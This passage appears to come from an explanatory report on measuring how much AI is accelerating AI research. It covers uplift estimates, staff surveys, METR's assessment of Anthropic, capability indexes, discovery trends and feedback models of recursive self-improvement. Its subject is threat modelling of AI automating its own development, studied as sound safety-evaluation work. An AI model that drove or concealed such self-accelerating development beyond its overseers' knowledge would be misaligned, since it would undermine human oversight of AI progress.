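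Despite these caveats, Kwa gives 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate of the uplift. His colleague Nate Rush agrees that an uplift of two is plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times, and Kwa's simplest formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6. Rush also worries more about who counts as a contributor. Anthropic averages over everyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months, so the average could rise if occasional contributors stopped coding.

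Rush has the better argument on the code figure alone, because modest, plausible corrections would bring the estimate below two. But those corrections don't show that the true uplift is below two, since Kwa's calculation leaves out the help AI gives with other work. If AI also made that work 1.3 times as productive, his simplest estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

Research as a whole speeds up less than the researchers do, because it also needs computing power. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which an uplift of 2.83 makes research only 1.77 times as fast if computing power stays the same. This may be why Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI was well short of doubling the company's pace of progress. Evaluators can also estimate an acceleration factor from the models themselves, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)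 does.

### How far to trust people's own estimates

A simpler way to estimate uplift is to ask the researchers, but their estimates can be badly wrong. In the same METR trial, which randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa attributes this partly to inexperience with the tools. The models date from early 2025, so the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust self-estimates.

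METR later found it couldn't run such a trial, because developers were too unwilling to work without AI. Their unwillingness is some evidence that AI helps. But the people who gain most from AI are probably also the least likely to take part in future trials, and a trial without them would understate the benefit. In a METR survey, engineers and researchers reported an average uplift of around two. Anthropic's staff reported a median of four in March 2026.

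In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If output is proportional to headcount, this implies that agents make each remaining person at least 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as productive. Posing a trade-off may make people think harder than asking for a percentage does, but the choice was hypothetical.

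Repeating a survey may not give a reliable trend either. Chan and colleagues warn that people may overrate a tool while it is new, then underrate it once they expect more from it. They may also stop counting a task that AI has taken over, because they no longer think of it as part of their job.

The wording and follow-up of a survey can also affect its results. In early 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines this survey in detail. The key question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 45% would therefore have given the same answer as someone who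 put it at 1%.

Five people initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them individually and concluded that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It didn't follow up in the same way with people who had given low answers, so the process could correct only answers that were too high. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR found that Anthropic had counted the missing response as negative.

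Staff learned from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a threshold in its safety policy. The heading above the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this framing could encourage low estimates. The sample was also small. By comparison, METR surveyed 349 technical staff about their use of AI between February and April 2026, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

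METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it based this on evidence other than Anthropic's staff survey, including its own tests and months of public use. It recommended that the survey use more neutral wording and a larger sample, and that it let respondents choose an option for chances below 1% or enter any percentage. It also suggested that Anthropic track research spending and changes in algorithmic efficiency, which don't depend on what staff believe about their own productivity.

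## Measuring whether progress has sped up, and how much of that is due to AI

Uplift concerns the people doing the research. To find out whether the research is producing better models faster, evaluators put models from different years on one scale and compare the current rate of improvement with an earlier one. If the rate has risen, they must then work out how much of the rise is due to AI, because AI companies have also been buying more chips and hiring more people.

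### Many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark covers only a short stretch of progress before the leading models saturate it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI maintains, links many benchmarks so that harder ones can take over from easier ones. Each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, α. The expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

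A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the benchmark's steepness, α, is 1, a model whose capability is one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above the difficulty should score 88%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduce all the known scores.

This allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test, a new model scores 73% on a hard one, and a third model scores 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. The third model is two units above the easy test's difficulty and one unit below the hard test's, so the hard test is three units harder. The old model is level with the easy test's difficulty and the new model is one unit above the hard test's, so the new model is four units above the old one.

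Anthropic's version, AECI, uses the same method but adds the company's internal benchmarks, according to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. Evaluators then plot each model's score against its date and fit one line to the earlier period and another to the recent one. The acceleration factor is the ratio of the two slopes:

acceleration factor = points gained per year recently / points gained per year in the reference period

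In the forum post *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) estimates that Anthropic's scores have recently risen by 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier rate, they used to rise by about 15 points a year.

A steeper trend through the last few data points may not be a real acceleration. To check, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to past data and compared how well each one predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures it tried, including ECI, showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently due to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The agreement between the three is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all depend on well-defined tasks and would rise together if developers trained their models harder on such tasks.

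### Whether a point keeps its meaning

ECI can rank models even if a point represents different amounts of improvement at different parts of the scale, but calculating an acceleration factor requires every point to represent the same amount. Suppose the best models of four successive years score 100, 110, 120 and 140, so the last year's gain is double each earlier one. If each point above 120 represented only half as much real improvement, the last model's score should be 130 and there would be no acceleration, although the ranking would be the same.

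The spacing comes from an assumption about how many tasks the benchmark has at each level of difficulty, because a benchmark score is roughly the share of tasks within a model's ability. If a benchmark contains a few extremely hard tasks, going from 90% to 95% takes a larger improvement than the formula above implies. The formula would then give recent models too few points.

Saturation makes the top of the scale less precise. On a test of 500 questions with an α of 1, a model that scores 50% has a standard error of about 0.09 units of capability. At 98%, the standard error is 0.32 units, because a large change in capability changes only a few answers. Errors in the answer key make this worse. If 2% of the key's answers are wrong, even a perfect model will score about 98%, and the index will not distinguish it from a very good one.

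According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's tests of public models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Replacing saturated tests also changes the index. Anthropic based its score for Claude Opus 4.8 on 11 evaluations, down from 25 for earlier launches. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that this slightly shifted the scores of all the earlier models. Anyone calculating an acceleration factor should therefore take every score from the same edition of the index.

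### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed around fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

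METR didn't test the unreleased models itself, but it learned when each had become available to most of Anthropic's staff (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). This let METR place the unreleased models on the same timeline as the public ones. Without those dates, an outsider would see a model's effect on research before seeing the model.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, which is broader than what METR measured. It is uncertain how far the gains extend to open-ended work.

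The best evidence METR could publish is the trend in AECI. Since October 2025, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but according to Brinsa it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The choice of scale therefore affects the estimate more than noise in the scores does, and the scores alone can't show which scale is right.

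When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent speed-up is an error. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would make its own trend the better guide to its research.

Readers can't check much of the rest. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the redacted material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

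Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the unpublished case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, since METR's conclusion rested on more than AECI. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

Two details of the process affect how much to trust the result. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

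Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In its public report in August, the company said the speed-up from AI had not yet reached a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

### From an acceleration factor to AI's share

METR's subjective guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. A factor of 1.9 means that progress is faster than before by 0.9 of the old rate. If AI is responsible for 80% of that, the factor due to AI alone is:

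1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

Without AI, the other causes would have sped up progress by a factor of 1.18. Assuming that AI contributed little in the reference period, progress today is therefore 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6, times as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic's public statement in August also compared its research with what it would be without AI, so 1.6 is more comparable to that statement than 1.9.

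The result depends at least as much on the size of the acceleration as on AI's share of it:

| Acceleration factor | AI's part if its share is 50% | AI's part if its share is 80% | AI's part if its share is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.20 | 1.32 | 1.40 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 | 1.90 |
| 2.8 | 1.90 | 2.44 | 2.80 |

Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share of the acceleration, and some of the evidence METR used to estimate it is redacted. One way to test the estimate is to check whether researchers are working fast enough to explain the acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from the trend in the models to the researchers' speed. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

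Her argument starts from the fact that models improve through both more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles to four units and compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so algorithmic progress has tripled. Algorithmic research needs both labour and compute for experiments. If the two have equal weight in a Cobb–Douglas model and only labour has sped up, it must have sped up by a factor of nine (three squared).

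Cotra allows for uncertainty by using a range of two to three for algorithms, which gives an uplift of four to nine. She then raises her estimate to around ten, because researchers who work faster use up the easier ideas sooner. She notes that Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about twelve, but this is weak support because the figure comes from informal emoji polls on Slack, and METR treats it as very loose evidence.

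Kwa's estimate from merged code suggests a much smaller effect. Applying the same steps in reverse to his central uplift of 2.5 makes algorithmic progress about 1.6 (√2.5) times as fast and total progress about 1.3 times as fast. The two estimates may differ because Kwa published his in July and counted only help with coding, while METR's covers the period up to October. AECI may also overstate the acceleration, or less of it may be due to AI than METR believes.

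### Ruling out other causes

Training compute has been growing for years, so the reference rate already includes its effect. Compute could explain an acceleration only if it began growing faster. Evaluators can test this by comparing its growth before and after progress sped up. METR, which had the internal figures to do so, is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports this.

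Staff and computing for experiments are separate inputs, and money can buy more of both. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. If a company used such money to raise both its research staff and its experimental computing 50% above their usual path, then even without any help from AI, algorithms in Cotra's simple model would improve 1.5 times as fast and the models about 1.25 times as fast.

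An evaluator would therefore need to know how much hiring and experimental computing there was, and whether either had also sped up. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. METR itself judged that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI had become the main cause by October 2026.

A slow reference period can make progress appear to have accelerated even if it has only returned to its normal rate. If Anthropic's normal rate was 20 points a year but it gained only 15 during the reference period, a recent rate of 29 would give a factor of 1.9, when the fairer figure was 1.45. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. Evaluators can check for this by trying several reference periods or by using the fastest earlier one. Anthropic's safety policy uses the second approach, with a threshold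 that Cotra quotes as twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. She thinks Anthropic has probably crossed it, but a factor of 1.9 over a slow period would be weaker evidence of that than it appears.

A single jump can also look like a change in slope. If a company gains 15 points a year and one unusually large model adds 10 more, the year's total of 25 gives a factor of about 1.7, but progress returns to its old rate the next year. Mowshowitz observes that a single jump at Claude Mythos could explain the results from Anthropic's public models alone. The unreleased models make this explanation less likely, and including the latest of them raised the estimated factor from about 1.7 to 1.9.

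They don't rule out a mixture of the two. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits quite well. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and score within two points of them. dprkay thinks each pair is two versions of the same underlying model. If so, the unreleased versions add less independent evidence than two new models would. More models over the coming months will help distinguish a jump from a steeper slope, because the gap between the two widens with time.

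### Discoveries in security, mathematics and algorithms

If AI is speeding up research, the results should eventually show in records that don't depend on testing models. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) collected public counts of discoveries and looked for a change of slope around January 2026. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and METR's staff audited it but expect that some mistakes remain.

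The clearest change was in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit:

| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | Vulnerabilities in 2026 | Of these, marked as AI discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 26 |

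Credits like these offer a direct way to estimate how much of a speed-up is due to AI, but the results for OpenSSL and Microsoft are very different. At the 2025 rate, OpenSSL would have had about four vulnerabilities by 5 August. It had 35 more than that, and the number credited to AI equals about half of the increase. Microsoft would have had about 760 by 11 August. It had about 1,170 more, and the number credited to AI equals only 2% of the increase. Some of Microsoft's finders may have used AI without saying so. People may also have searched harder without AI because they feared AI-assisted attackers.

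Some of the new discoveries are serious. Epoch AI (2026) counted around 1,550 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity from notable organisations in June 2026, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used rose by only 10% in one database, while the number of known vulnerabilities rose by 45%. Exploitation often comes months or years after disclosure, so it may still catch up.

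METR found that progress in mathematics had probably sped up, but that the change was hard to measure. New combinatorics papers on the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but paper counts measure activity. Lists of famous open problems are better evidence of value, although mathematicians solve so few of them that a change in the rate is hard to detect. Ben Green's list of 100 problems had 13 solutions from 2019 to 2025, or just under two a year. In the roughly eight months after his December 2025 revision, mathematicians and AI systems solved two more and half of another. Even if we count the half as a whole, there would be about a one in eight chance of three or more solutions in that time at the old rate.

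Another list contains the eighteen problems that the mathematician Stephen Smale set out in 1998. In 2026, Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable settled one of them by finding a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map can be reversed. That result is far stronger evidence of what AI can do than any of these trends, but one solution hardly changes the trend for a list on which only five problems have been solved. Evaluators need many results of similar difficulty to detect a change in the rate of progress.

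METR saw no clear acceleration in any of its seven series on algorithms, the area closest to AI research. The series on the chess engine Stockfish is one of the best, because a third party tests every development version in 20,000 games against the same frozen opponent on the same machine. Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, with no sign of speeding up. Gurobi, a commercial program for solving optimisation problems, had yearly gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% from 2022 to 2025, though its 2026 release might change the trend.

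In its study, METR suggests several reasons for the differences between fields. Companies may have spent far more on using AI to find vulnerabilities, or those problems may suit AI better. AI companies may also keep their algorithmic discoveries secret, in which case these public series would miss the acceleration that METR later found inside Anthropic. And AI could be helping even where the slope is steady, since improvements to a mature program may take more and more work to find.

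### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, one of METR's seven series, is closer to AI research than chess is. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Every record includes the code, so researchers can trace who contributed each improvement and where the idea came from.

In April 2026, METR classified the 77 records that 36 contributors had set since May 2024. Together, these records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas by 3.0, and ideas invented during the contest by 1.6. These factors multiply to give roughly the total speed-up. Grouped by depth instead, shallow and moderate changes together accounted for a factor of about 21, and deeper ideas for only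 about 1.5.

The record history credits four of the 77 improvements to AI agents, each with a human partner. All four were shallow or moderate, and none was an invention. In one case, an agent found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months without anyone noticing. Recent human records were often no deeper, so these four cases can't show that agents' ideas are shallower than people's. The history also omits failed attempts, the computing power used, and how closely people guided the agents.

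By August, AI had received credit for five records, which still made up a fairly small share of total progress. Improvement was slow from January to August 2025 and has been regular since, possibly in part because contributors used AI without crediting it. Credits therefore set a lower limit on AI's contribution, much as they do for vulnerabilities.

The contest also allows a comparison between AI and an estimated amount of human work. The Decoder reports that METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately asked a model to estimate the effort behind each record. Both methods gave about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The estimate is very uncertain. Most of the contributors' time went into ideas that didn't work, but that time belongs in the comparison because agents also spend money on failures.

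Agents can do much better when someone gives them the task and plenty of time. The company Prime Intellect ran them on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. The baseline took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps after 8.7 days, closing 81.7% of the gap, and Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6% in 2.9 days. Neither beat the human record, and the models may have learned some of the winning ideas from public code or papers. Starting agents from the latest record would prevent them from just copying earlier entries, though they could still draw on the published research behind those entries.

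## Forecasting from the measurements

METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, but a forecast also requires estimating whether the speed-up will continue. That depends on two opposing effects. Better AI can do more research, but each further improvement gets harder to find. Most forecasts of recursive self-improvement weigh these effects using a small model borrowed from the economics of innovation.

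### The feedback model

Let A be the level of AI software, so that if A doubles, developers need half as much computing power for the same result. Let L be the amount of research labour, whether people or agents supply it. The growth rate of A is:

g = c × L^a × A^(−b)

The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent a describes how strongly progress responds to extra labour, and b describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If b is 1 and labour stays the same, each doubling of A halves the growth rate.

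Now suppose AI does all the research, so that L grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(a−b). It rises over time if a is greater than b and falls if a is smaller. With b = 1, the growth rate compared with its starting value is:

| Doublings of A | a = 1.2 | a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 0.25 |

When a is 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. If the first takes nine months, infinitely many doublings would occur in less than six years. That can't happen, so something the model leaves out would have to slow the doublings before then.

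Nobody can observe a or b directly, but history gives their ratio. If software improved at a steady rate while companies kept hiring, the extra labour must have just offset the growing difficulty. In that case, a/b equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts these at 0.92 and 0.86 a year on a logarithmic scale, or about 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold, so a/b is 1.07. Tadepalli also lists earlier estimates for several kinds of software. The last column shows what each central estimate implies if b is 1:

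| Software | a/b | Range | Change in growth rate with each doubling of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | +5% |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | +85% |
| Computer vision, first study | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | +15% |
| Computer vision, second study | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | +20% |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | −11% |

All but one of the ranges include 1, so most of these studies are consistent with growth either speeding up or slowing down. The ratio also determines the direction of the change but not its size. If a were 0.6 and b were 0.5, the ratio would still be 1.2, but growth would rise by only 7% with each doubling.

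### What an acceleration factor can't settle

Indexes such as ECI roughly measure g. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores have risen by a fairly constant amount with each doubling of training compute. If better software has the same effect as more compute, the points gained per year are proportional to g.

The two cases in the first table differ by a factor of 1.32 after one doubling of A and 1.74 after two. The top of METR's 95% interval for Anthropic is 1.87 times the bottom. Software would therefore have to double more than twice before the two cases differed by as much as the ends of that interval. Other assumptions about the scale widen the interval further.

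Even a precise acceleration factor wouldn't show whether a is greater than b, because a single jump in labour also speeds up progress. Suppose a is 0.8 and b is 1, and agents suddenly multiply a company's research labour (L) by ten. Growth in software quality (A) becomes 6.3 times as fast, then slows by 13% each time A doubles, even though L keeps growing in proportion to A. The software would have to become 10,000 times better before growth returned to its old rate, so an acceleration that eventually fades could still change AI enormously.

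Cotra observes that a naive extrapolation from METR's estimate implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Past data don't show whether it will compound. For three of the four measures that Epoch AI tested, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models began with a one-off jump and was two to three times as steep. This suggests a new technique followed by steady progress, but several curves that keep getting steeper also fit the data well.

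A drifting measure could make a slowdown look like an acceleration. Suppose a is 0.8, so the true growth rate falls by 13% with each doubling. If the measure's overstatement grows by 32% over the same period, measured growth rises by 15%, as it would if a were 1.2 and the measure didn't drift. That much drift is quite possible. In the toy model of a judge with a growing bias, the overstatement grew by 31% in five rounds. An index built from fixed answers should drift less than a judge, but its overstatement would also grow if developers trained ever harder on the kinds of tasks it contains.

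### Compute and other bottlenecks

So far, the model assumes that labour is all research needs. Agents also need computing power to run experiments, and companies can't buy chips as quickly as they can copy software. The simplest way to add this is to replace L with research effort:

effort = L^w × E^(1−w)

If E, the compute for experiments, stays fixed, growth speeds up only if a × w is greater than b, where w is the weight of labour. With equal weights for labour and compute, an a of 1.2 has the effect of 0.6, so growth falls by 24% with each doubling instead of rising by 15%.

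The right weight is uncertain. In a model of technology as a whole, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70% of research and development spending. With that weight, the ratio a/b would have to exceed 1.43. AI companies spend relatively more on chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. With a weight of one third, a/b would have to exceed 3.

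The formula also assumes that extra labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) relaxes this assumption with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which Kwa used for code and other work. If σ is 0.5 and the weights are equal, ten times as much labour raises effort by a factor of 1.8, and unlimited labour only doubles it. Effort has a ceiling whenever σ is below 1. Growth could then keep speeding up only if improvements got easier to find as software advanced, and in that case human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI. If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute, and the condition is again that a exceeds b.

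Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but their results were inconclusive. Better software also reduces the compute a given experiment needs, which would ease the shortage. This wouldn't help much if researchers had to run larger experiments as models grew, and Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether they would have to.

Time can also be a bottleneck. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory that couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers joined. Training runs contain steps that must wait for earlier ones, and a million agents are useful only if they avoid repeating one another's work. If methods for dividing up research improve as fast as the supply of agents, the usual forecast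 holds. If they improve more slowly, an explosion may come later, or growth may settle at a higher but steady rate. Trammell expects that switching from people to agents could bring a large one-time gain, because agents can share code and experiment logs without years of education.

### The estimates of 2026

Cunningham and colleagues break the feedback loop into three links and multiply the links' strengths. The loop can sustain its own acceleration if the product is greater than 1.

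1. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both roughly tripled each year, so the return is 1.
2. The second link is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra ECI point. They have almost no direct evidence about this.
3. The third is the number of ECI points that better algorithms add. It is about 6.5 for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency, or 4.5 for each doubling.

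The second link therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point. Their rough estimate uses the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence of any uplift. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the 15% threshold.

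The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it measures the productivity of people, who are only one part of research effort. But the gain per point may have risen recently, which the average would not show. If uplift rose to only 1.2 over the first eight points and then to 4 over the next eight, the later gain would be 16% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is getting stronger.

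The threshold is just as uncertain. The paper cites estimates of algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year. At that rate, with the same growth in research effort, the threshold would fall to about 7%, so 9% would exceed it. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

Tadepalli separates two kinds of improvement. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more of the work that AI can already do, while greater capability lets AI take on more kinds of work. With efficiency gains alone, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and with capability gains alone, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks. A lasting acceleration therefore needs both, and the slower of the two limits its rate.

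Tadepalli's figure of 1.07 covers efficiency. The capability estimate relies on METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before, assuming that longer tasks keep getting rarer in the same pattern. The resulting return, which also has to exceed 1, is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

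In 49% of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, both returns were greater than 1. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, which could be one of the biggest obstacles. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations, which is a more robust result.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic:

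R = (potential gain × share that reaches the next model) / rate at which research gets harder

Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below. In the simple model, where all of the gain survives review, training and release, R equals a/b. Suppose the potential gain, a, is 1.6 and the rate of hardening, b, is 1. If only half the gain survives, R is 0.8. If a company improves its reviews so that three quarters survives, R rises to 1.2, even though its agents are no better.

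Buying chips or hiring staff can speed up progress without changing R. A company can therefore progress quickly with R below 1, or raise R above 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. The length of the development cycle also limits how fast gains compound. If R is 1.2 and a cycle takes half a year, an extra gain can grow by at most 44% a year, however much research the company does in between.

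Burtsev also shows that a group of companies can cross the threshold even if no single company has. If each of two companies has an R of 0.8 by itself and gains another 0.4 from the other's discoveries, their joint R is 1.2. Assessing only one company could miss this. Burtsev's scenarios show what follows from different assumptions, but no direct evidence yet determines their main parameters.

Cunningham and colleagues place the loop below the threshold, while Tadepalli places it roughly at it. Both could be right. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strongly recent models fed back into research while people still did much of it. Tadepalli estimates how the loop would behave later, as the share of work that needs people shrinks towards zero.

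Neither result shows that AI would become better at everything. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research isn't enough to produce superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues describe one way Reed could be right. The loop needs only the skills that improve algorithms, so progress could speed up in coding and other tasks with easily checked answers but not in the rest of the economy.

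### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Most expected AI to progress from assistant to autonomous developer, but they disagreed about what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

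The interviews are better evidence of how researchers reason than of what the field believes. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten came through personal contacts or recommendations. The interviews also took place before the models of 2026 existed. Seventeen participants expected companies to keep more of their best research models for internal use, which would mean that forecasts from public data were already out of date when they were made.

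Numerical forecasts often concern different events. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute, which combines training compute with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that AI could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast is about full automation, which might not lead to an explosion if improvements got harder quickly enough. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

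### Measurements that would narrow the range

Tadepalli finds that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress met both conditions, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Existing estimates of the rate differ by a factor of about ten.

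A company could measure its efficiency by fixing a set of tasks and a required score, then recording every few months the least computing power needed to reach that score. It would also have to record how much research effort went into each gain. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines recursive gain partly as needing less work for a comparable further improvement, and notes that progress can speed up while each step takes more work. For example, a company might double its efficiency in six months instead of twelve, but with four times the research effort.

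This still wouldn't show how much a better model helps with research, which is the most uncertain relationship according to METR's note. Researchers could test this directly by giving similar teams either the old model or the new one, with the same budget for experiments. If the new model scored three ECI points higher, research productivity would have to rise by about 50% to meet the 15% threshold. Repeating the test with each new model would show whether the effect was growing, and varying the budget would show how much compute limits it.

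Trammell suggests measuring the effect of adding agents by giving larger and larger groups of them the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed time. Companies could also publish more data. Cunningham and colleagues found none on the share of research spending that goes to running agents. As a cheap substitute for experiments, they suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

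### Early signs of a plateau

Growth models forecast how fast software will improve, but not what researchers will discover. Tests of novelty can't predict discoveries either, because an observer who could predict next month's discovery in detail would have a low loss on it, so it wouldn't count as novel. The tests might still show when agents are running out of new things to find.

Progress can stall even while agents keep doing well at the work they can do. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares a research agent to a robot that helps pick apples, because agents have so far made only the easy improvements, the low-hanging fruit. Suppose two procedures each account for half the cost of training a model, and agents can improve only one of them. If the total cost starts at 100, doubling that procedure's efficiency three times lowers it to 75, then 62.5, then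 56.3. It can never fall below 50, because the other procedure still costs that much.

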